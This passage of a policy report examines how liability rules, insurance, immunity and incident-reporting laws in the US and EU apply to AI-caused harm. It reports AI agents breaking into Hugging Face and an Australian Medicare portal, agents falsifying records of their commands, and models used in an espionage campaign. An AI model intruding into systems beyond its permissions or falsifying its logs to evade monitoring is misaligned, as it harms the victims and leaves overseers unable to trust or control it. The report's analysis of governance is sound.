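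The compliance guidance could still affect developers by showing them what prosecutors expect. American prosecutors already consider how well a company tried to prevent wrongdoing when they decide whether to charge it. But good procedures would not entitle a company to an acquittal, as they can under the British defence. At the task force's request, other parts of the department must also notify it before they open AI investigations or seek charges. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

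## Proposals to change who pays: strict liability, insurance, caps and immunity

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. That reason is weaker if victims have trouble winning in court, and weaker still if the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Several proposals would strengthen this incentive by changing who pays and when. Others would protect developers from lawsuits, because their supporters think the threat of huge claims keeps useful products off the market.

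### Why ordinary liability may deter too little

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. A developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster saves an expected $30 million a year by installing it. A developer with only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so it saves an expected $6 million. In millions of dollars:

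$$0.003 \times 10{,}000 = 30, \qquad 0.003 \times 2{,}000 = 6$$

The smaller developer is financially better off without the safeguard, which would pay for itself only if the developer had at least about $6.7 billion to lose. Victims would bear $8 billion of any disaster. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The richest developers could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but a pandemic can cost trillions, more than any company could pay.

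The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution, since managers could lose their jobs and customers after a disaster even if the victims recovered nothing. But it also assumes that victims always win their cases, when they will often lose.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced models in the same way. A developer would reply that chatbots are not uncommon, because hundreds of millions of people use them.

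Strict liability helps when victims struggle to prove carelessness, but not when the developer has too little money to pay for the harm. If victims can prove carelessness only half the time, a developer able to pay $10 billion saves an expected $15 million from the safeguard, which is less than it costs, so the developer goes without it. Strict liability raises the saving to $30 million, so the developer installs it. For the developer with $2 billion, the saving rises from $3 million to $6 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

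It also doesn't prevent disputes about causation. A developer could still argue that the criminal would have used another model, or that his crime was a superseding cause. The rule fits control incidents better, because there is no criminal to blame.

Critics object that strict liability would make developers pay even for disasters that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Developers might then withhold models whose benefits go mostly to other people, such as patients. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer often earns nothing from users who could expose it to enormous claims.

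### Punitive damages for near disasters

Weil proposes making AI companies pay earlier for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. If a model caused a modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. Someone would still need to have suffered a loss in order to sue.

Suppose the failure that causes the $10 billion disaster also causes an average of ten smaller incidents per disaster. If courts divide the $8 billion that the smaller developer could not pay among those ten incidents, it owes an extra $800 million in punitive damages for each one. A safeguard that prevents the same share of both kinds of event prevents an expected 0.03 smaller incidents a year. That saves the developer an expected $24 million a year on top of the original $6 million, so it installs the safeguard.

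This depends on having enough smaller incidents before a disaster. With only two per disaster, each award would have to be $4 billion, of which the developer could pay half. The safeguard would then save the developer $18 million in total, so it would go without it. If a biological attack were the first serious harm a model contributed to, there would have been no earlier case to bring.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. On a $5 million loss, that suggests a limit of about $45 million. The Court has sometimes allowed a higher ratio when the potential harm was much larger than the actual harm, as in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where it upheld a $10 million punitive award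 for a $19,000 loss. But a jury would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts could give very different answers about the Hugging Face attack, for example. Companies would also have more reason to hide near disasters.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure against losses they can't pay themselves. If the smaller developer had to buy $10 billion of cover, the safeguard would reduce its insurer's expected claims by $30 million a year. The insurer could offer a discount of more than $20 million for installing the safeguard, and the developer would install it.

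Insurance rewards the developer for adding the safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether it works. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, a fully insured developer saves nothing by being careful, whereas it would save $6 million without insurance. Nineteenth-century boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect customers' boilers. They could learn which precautions mattered because explosions were common, but insurers have no comparable record of AI-enabled catastrophes.

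Insurance also depends on the liability rules. In comments on the website of LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call insurance a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. A liability insurer pays victims only what its customer owes them, so if a developer can defeat every claim, its insurer pays little more than lawyers' fees.

#### What insurers will cover

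Insurers in 2026 are unlikely to sell anyone $10 billion of cover for this kind of loss. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated that cyber insurance premiums worldwide came to about $15 billion in 2024, so a single $10 billion loss would equal two thirds of that year's premiums. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 3% of the loss.

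Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Specialist insurers sell separate AI cover, but for much smaller amounts. Many commercial policies have long excluded harm from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Cyber insurance policies often exclude attacks by states, so the insurer has to know who the attacker was. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war by Russia. A New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that their exclusions did not apply, and the parties settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had told its members to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair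 a country's ability to function or defend itself. It also required policies to set out how the parties would attribute an attack.

Under one model exclusion clause, the main test is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state. If it has not, the insurer may draw its own reasonable inference. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so evidence from the AI model's host could decide whether the victim gets paid. Suppose group A in the earlier illustration worked for a state. An analyst with only the generated code would put the probability that group A was responsible at 27%, too low to justify refusing the claim. The host's payment record raises that probability to 92%.

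The US government's terrorism insurance programme has a similar problem with motive. It shares insurers' losses after very large attacks, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies that the attackers meant to coerce civilians or influence the government. An attack by an extortionist, or by an AI agent that strayed outside a test, wouldn't qualify.

### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of American nuclear power plants bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the total.

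Today the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the Act limits liability and commits Congress to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. This is a political promise and does not guarantee a particular sum.

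The insurance covers anyone liable for the accident, including the reactor's suppliers, so victims can claim from a single source. Many other countries go further by making only the operator liable. For a major release of radiation, American operators give up several defences, which makes their liability close to strict.

This would pay the victims of a $10 billion disaster, but it gives the company responsible little reason to prevent one. The safeguard would lower the company's premium for $500 million of insurance and its risk of having to pay a share of $166 million. Together these benefits are worth about $2 million a year to the company, compared with $6 million under ordinary liability. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, since they need a government licence and an accident can destroy a reactor worth billions. An AI developer needs no such licence, and an attack on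 somebody else's network doesn't damage its model.

A smaller pool could work better. If five developers each agreed to pay $2 billion towards any member's disaster, the member adopting the safeguard would still save only $6 million. But the other four would save $24 million between them, so they would have good reason to make the safeguard a condition of membership. Nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. To do the same, AI developers would have to let competitors, or an inspector they all trusted, examine their security.

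A pool could also pay victims when investigators can't tell which member's model the attacker used. Who should be liable for an altered open-weight model is less clear. If the original developer always paid, the firm that removed the refusals in the hospital example would have no financial reason to stop.

### Immunity and safe harbours

The case for immunity is that developers sell general-purpose tools and cannot supervise everything their customers do. Juries see only the case that went wrong, not the millions of harmless uses, and courts in different states may disagree about the same safeguard. A lawsuit might also put a small company out of business even if the company would eventually have won.

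Congress has accepted similar arguments before. A 2005 law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, unless they knowingly broke a law on selling guns and the violation led to the harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on this law to reject Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies. A similar law for AI could end many misuse cases but would not affect control incidents.

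Childhood vaccines are a more attractive precedent because the victims still get paid. After lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market, Congress limited claims against them in 1986 and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

Full immunity would reduce the developer's $6 million saving from the safeguard to nothing. A safe harbour, which protects only companies that meet set conditions, can give a much stronger incentive to install it. Suppose the yearly chance of the disaster is 1.2% without the safeguard and 0.9% with it, and the smaller developer would lose every case. Its expected liability without the safeguard is $24 million a year. If installing the safeguard removes that liability completely, the developer saves more than the $20 million the safeguard costs.

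A developer that gets immunity by meeting set conditions has no legal reason to do more, and victims of any disaster that still happens recover nothing from it. Lawmakers would also have to choose the right conditions. Ohio has a safe harbour for data breaches at companies that follow recognised security standards, but standards for containing AI agents are much newer and could soon be out of date.

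The main economic argument against shielding companies from liability, made by participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, is that companies bear the cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to others. Several experts also said that liability had improved safety where it existed. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, urges lawmakers to hold back for a few years, but it starts by recognising that ordinary common law applies to AI, unlike internet services, which have a statutory shield for content their users post.

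#### The Treasury Secretary's refusal

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes a federal liability waiver for AI companies. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that on 15 September 2026 he told the House Financial Services Committee not to give them a "blank check on liability". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him as saying on CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield", and that the Hugging Face attack was the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

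Bessent said the companies had asked for an exemption, but the public evidence is mixed. According to FedScoop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That appears to mean relief from competition law, which would not stop a victim from suing. OpenAI had come closer to what Bessent described by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI. Bessent's statements reflect the administration's position in September, but Congress would decide on any federal waiver.

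Some members of Congress instead want to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A House Democrat released draft legislation to do so in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Its best-known figures, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, limit when the government may block a model, not how much victims can claim.

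According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk of such harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order blocking a model, from a federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe the department no deference and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause.

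Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that the company had circulated the draft, in a statement that appears in thezvi's critical post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft preserves state common law on liability. If he is right, a company that lost $5 million in a break-in and the victims of a $10 billion disaster could both sue just as they can now.

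The draft could still affect some lawsuits because, according to Hashim, it would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. States could therefore lose the ability to have a dangerous model shut down, even if victims could still seek damages. This might matter in suits like the one thezvi mentions, in which eight states want a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

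Critics complained that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino called the draft's wording on overriding state law "not precise enough" and that Anthropic promised to rewrite it. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft.

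Under this draft, the smaller developer in the calculation would still save only $6 million from the safeguard, because its liability would stay the same. The blocking power would probably not make up the difference. A $10 billion disaster is well above the threshold, but a court is unlikely to call it imminent when its annual probability is about 1%.

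## What existing laws require to be reported

No US federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA noted in September 2026. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI incidents to be reported. Older reporting laws cover cyberattacks, outbreaks and accidents with dangerous materials, whether or not AI played a part.

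Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide a reporting duty into four elements: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of these is missing. The table compares the main laws on all four elements and shows who has to report.

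| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if urgent | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; suitable authority if urgent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
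| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National regulator, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Administrative fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
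| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaw that attackers are exploiting, or severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, from December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in important sectors | Significant cyber incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National response team or regulator | Maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most essential organisations |
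| US CIRCIA, once its final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Subpoena, then possible contempt of court |
| US securities rule | Public companies | Material cyber incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Securities enforcement |
| International Health Regulations | Governments | Possible international health emergency | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | World Health Organization (WHO) | None |
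| Nuclear accident convention | Governments | Radioactive release that may cross a border | At once | Affected states and the IAEA | None |
| US chemical release law (CERCLA) | Person in charge of the site | Release above a set quantity | At once | National Response Center | Fines or prosecution |
| US select agent rules | Registered laboratories | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin | At once, with a form within 7 days | Health or agriculture department | Fines or prosecution |

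### The narrow definition in California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a "frontier model", which means a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
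- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Help that only repeats information available elsewhere does not count.

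The oversight condition may exclude even very destructive attacks if humans supervised them. The people behind GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude, chose the targets and approved the main steps. If they had caused $2 billion in damage, Anthropic could have argued that it had nothing to report because humans had supervised the attack.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that in SB 53 only the clause on deception applies before anyone has been harmed. They quote the law as also covering weight theft that leads to property damage, but that wording comes from its whistleblower chapter, where it helps define which employees are protected. Companies themselves must report weight theft only if it results in death or injury, which makes the criticism stronger.

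They also object to the gap below the two thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. A breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would reach neither. By comparison, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms set thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000.

New York copied California's definition. An earlier version of its RAISE Act had instead required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

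The deadlines in California and New York differ in when they start as well as in length. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, and a company could investigate for weeks before accepting that it has discovered one. New York's 72 hours can start sooner, when the developer learns enough "to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). OpenAI had recorded its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September. The intrusion injured nobody and would probably not have met the definition of a reportable incident in either state. If it had, and OpenAI had understood it by 12 August, the report would have been due by 15 August in New York and 27 August in California.

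Both states can fine only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine for ignoring it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Neither state's law places a duty on companies that only host a model, even though the host is often best placed to detect an attack.

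California and New York exempt individual reports from freedom-of-information laws, so the public won't see them. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries describe risks, so they need not mention particular accidents.

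### The European AI rules

The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

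A single death is therefore enough to meet the definition. But it excludes near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note, because someone must have been harmed. The definition can also be hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues observe that a developer would have to identify every relevant fundamental-rights obligation and then work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data.

#### High-risk systems

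Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Under the Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops a system or model and puts its name on it. Providers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, *Article 73*, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postponed some of the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until those obligations begin.

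The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The European Commission's AI Office now supervises many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and the courts. Providers under the Office's supervision report directly to it, with the same deadlines as before. The Office's new powers date from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

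#### General-purpose models

Article 55 matters more for attacks carried out with a chatbot or a general-purpose agent. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act sets no specific deadline. Schwab and colleagues consider the duty incomplete because there is no particular day on which a provider has clearly broken it.

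The EU's Code of Practice fills this gap for companies that sign it. They promise a first report within these periods of learning that their model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including the theft of its weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

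Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but Article 55 also binds companies that don't sign.

The Code also defines near misses, but it does not automatically require providers to report them. The provider that observes a near miss first judges whether the event seriously undermines its earlier case that the model's risks were acceptable. If the provider decides that it does, the AI Office is likely to learn of the near miss through a revised safety document before it receives any incident report.

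#### One system, one occurrence

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the guidance for assuming that a single AI system causes a single failure. The paper cites German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices without any agreement between the owners. No individual algorithm had malfunctioned, so it would be hard to say which provider should report. The paper also calls for a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents that providers miss or keep quiet about.

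Fernández Ashman and colleagues' other example is GTG-1002, a campaign split into harmless-looking tasks, which they argue would not clearly be reportable under the draft guidance. They are right that many small steps can add up to a serious attack, but this campaign would probably have fallen outside Article 73 anyway, because a general coding tool is not normally a high-risk system. The guidance also can't narrow the law, so regulators could still treat linked events as one incident, though companies are likely to follow the guidance when they decide what to report.

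The EU's financial rules require firms to add together incidents that share a root cause, and the US securities rule counts "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" as one incident, but California's SB 53 applies its thresholds to "a single incident". If a criminal used one model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but they might meet SB 53's $1 billion threshold only if the state counted the thefts as one incident.

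### Cybersecurity laws

Cybersecurity laws mostly put the duty to report on the victim or on the maker of the product that the attacker exploited. They rarely require a report from the company whose AI model was used to carry out the attack.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. If an AI agent breaks into a business through an unknown flaw in its file-sharing program, the program's maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting the flaw, and details within 72 hours of learning this. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The Act's provisions on fines don't apply until 11 December 2027. The Act mostly leaves out services that run entirely online, so many hosted AI models fall outside it.

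The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. They must report significant incidents, which are those that have caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss. A hospital that stops an intruder shortly before they lock its records may have to report the incident, whereas most AI laws would not require a report because nobody was harmed. Organisations may also report less serious near misses voluntarily. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state must write the reporting duty into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

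The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report anything under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version, and then aimed for May 2026. In early 2026 it was still consulting companies about the rule's scope.

The securities rule is already in force. It requires a public company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. The rule covers incidents on the company's own systems, so it doesn't cover cases where the company's AI agent attacks someone else's. A developer might still have to tell investors about a very expensive accident under the general rules against misleading them, but those rules have no four-day deadline.

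None of these four laws requires a company to say whether the attacker used AI. A final NIS2 report must give the likely cause, and a CIRCIA report must describe the attacker's methods if the victim knows them, so a victim that knew the attacker used AI could say so in either report.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear duties

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must always notify the WHO of four diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza. They must also report any other outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it is likely to spread abroad, and it is likely to lead to limits on travel or trade. Gomez and colleagues see the always-notify list as a model for AI because it requires governments to report even a single case, without waiting for a death toll.

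The International Health Regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so they would cover a biological attack planned with a chatbot. However, they would apply only once people or animals were ill, and they don't require countries to report how the attacker learned to make the weapon. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which could slow warnings about an outbreak there.

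The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, likewise ties reporting to a release of radioactive material. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires governments to declare their relevant chemicals and factories every year, but it imposes no general duty to report a chemical attack.

Some national and EU rules require reports about materials that could be used in an attack, before any attack happens. An American laboratory that discovers a missing vial of anthrax must tell the authorities immediately. The US policy of November 2026 also requires certified DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders. In the EU, shops and online marketplaces that sell certain chemicals used to make explosives must report suspicious purchases and attempted purchases within 24 hours. Shops may therefore have to report customers they turn away, but chatbot companies usually don't have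 to report users who are refused instructions for using the same chemicals.

The rules on outbreaks, accidents and materials don't require information about AI either. A laboratory's theft report describes what is missing and when staff last saw it. Only a later police investigation would reveal whether the thief had consulted an AI model.

### Outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer of their own, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, the UK and the EU. By July 2026 they had 105 records on serious incident reporting. Of these, 27 were provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 were cases where they had searched for a provision and confirmed there was none. These are counts of records, not countries, but they reflect a real gap. Eight jurisdictions, including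 Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no provision, and France and Germany had only the EU's.

Most of the 27 provisions are weak. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a definite deadline. Only three have both a deadline and a stated consequence. Two of those are in the EU AI Act, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for AI providers to report serious incidents. Brazil's general AI bill would create one, but legislators have been considering it for more than three years.

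Some countries handle AI incidents through reporting systems they built for other purposes. Indian guidelines include AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report to the national cyber response team within six hours. Israel's money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes or generative AI. South Korea's voluntary guidance asks financial companies to report as soon as they fear an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system. Such systems are quick to set up because the regulator already knows the companies. But they keep their original reporting criteria, so a dangerous AI failure may go unreported if it leaks no data and interrupts no service.

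*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) claims that by May 2026 only the EU and California required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports. The Brazilian and Indian provisions suggest this is overstated, though it is nearly right about binding duties on developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a broader World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

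### Four test events

The table below applies these laws to four events. It assumes that the developer is large enough for all the AI laws to apply, that New York's law is in force, and that the developer has signed the EU's Code.

| Event | California and New York | EU AI rules | Cyber laws | CBRN laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model refuses to help with a weapon | No report | No report | No report | No report |
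| An agent enters another company's system and injures nobody | Usually no report | Developer may have to report within 5 days | Victim may have to report | No report |
| Somebody steals a model's weights | Report only if death or injury follows | Developer reports within 5 days | Public company reports if material | No report |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies | Usually no report | Developer reports if it learns of its model's role | Hospital usually reports | No report |

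#### The refused request

If a man asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses and the company closes his account, neither the state laws nor the AI Act requires a report, because no harm has occurred. The CBRN laws don't cover the company either, since they apply to governments, laboratories and suppliers. American law allows but does not require the company to give his messages to the police if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, whereas it must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house.

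The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This might cover a user who describes a planned attack, but an abstract question about chemistry would not be enough. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a service that stores users' content.

Even a purpose-built rule might miss cases like this one. Gomez and colleagues designed a framework under which CBRN assistance triggers an international response without proof of harm. When they applied it to ten incidents, it still excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison.

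#### The agent in somebody else's system

This resembles what happened at Hugging Face. Loss of control counts in California and New York only if it kills or injures someone, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. The agents falsified some records of their commands, in a test that OpenAI had not designed to provoke deception. But the clause also requires that the falsification was a way to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether both conditions were met, and METR's finding that the changes were small would help it argue that they were not.

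In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches could apply. A developer might argue that a break-in without serious harm is not a serious incident under the Act, or that the Act doesn't cover an experimental model it has never released. The victim may have its own duty to report, particularly if the agent saw personal data, but it can only report that the intruder is unknown. None of the laws in the comparison requires the developer to tell the victim who the intruder was.

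#### The stolen weights

California doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, even though the thief can use the model as freely as if it were open-weight. If the thief uses it in a deadly attack six months later, the developer has to report only once it discovers the connection, which is hard to do without logs. By then the authorities have lost six months they could have spent looking for the thief.

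The Code's five-day deadline directly covers theft, which is the clearest advantage of the European rules. In the United States, a public company would have to disclose a theft that mattered to investors. That filing is public, so the thief can read it too. Its purpose is to inform shareholders, so it may contain little that helps the police.

#### The hospital attack

In the earlier example, a criminal locked a hospital's records, the hospital lost $20 million and a patient died. An EU hospital of that size would have to send an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. An American hospital that lost control of more than 500 patients' data has up to 60 days to tell the federal health department. It would also have to report to CISA within 72 hours under CIRCIA if the law's final rule covers the hospital.

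Whether the developer must report depends on the jurisdiction. One death and $20 million are far below California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the clause on loss of control probably doesn't apply because a criminal was directing the model. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to report the death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. In the example, it would probably never learn this, because a reseller hosted the altered model. The reseller has the logs, but hosting the model does not by itself make the reseller the provider.

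So the authorities would probably learn about the attack but not that AI was used in it. If the developer did find out and report it, its report would go to the AI Office, while the hospital's would go to a national cyber team. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining such reports.

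## The case for compulsory incident reporting, and the case against

Few of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 clearly fell under a law requiring the developer to report them. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay about AI systems that escape their limits, argues that everything known about such failures was disclosed voluntarily. That is nearly right. Hugging Face announced its own break-in, and OpenAI identified itself five days later without being ordered to. Supporters of compulsory reporting think voluntary disclosure is too fragile to rely on. Opponents fear that a legal duty would add paperwork and discourage candour.

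### Why companies may report too little

The company that runs an agent often holds the only record that can reveal an accident. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No victim or regulator could have run that search. Yet even Anthropic's initial scan, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and found break-ins at three organisations, missed a separate batch, SecurityWeek (2026) reports. Anthropic came across that batch in August while compiling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in there, dating from January.

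The developer also bears most of the cost of disclosure, while others get most of the benefit. Suppose that disclosing an accident costs a developer $5 million in legal fees, lost customers and staff time, and earns it goodwill worth $500,000. The victim saves $2 million by fixing the weakness, and ten other developers save $1 million each by correcting the same mistake in their own tests. The disclosure costs $5 million and is worth $12.5 million in total, but the developer loses $4.5 million by making it, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet.

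A victim can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. OpenAI had recorded its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August, but the agency that runs the portal did not confirm the flaw and take the site offline until 15 September. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those 34 days.

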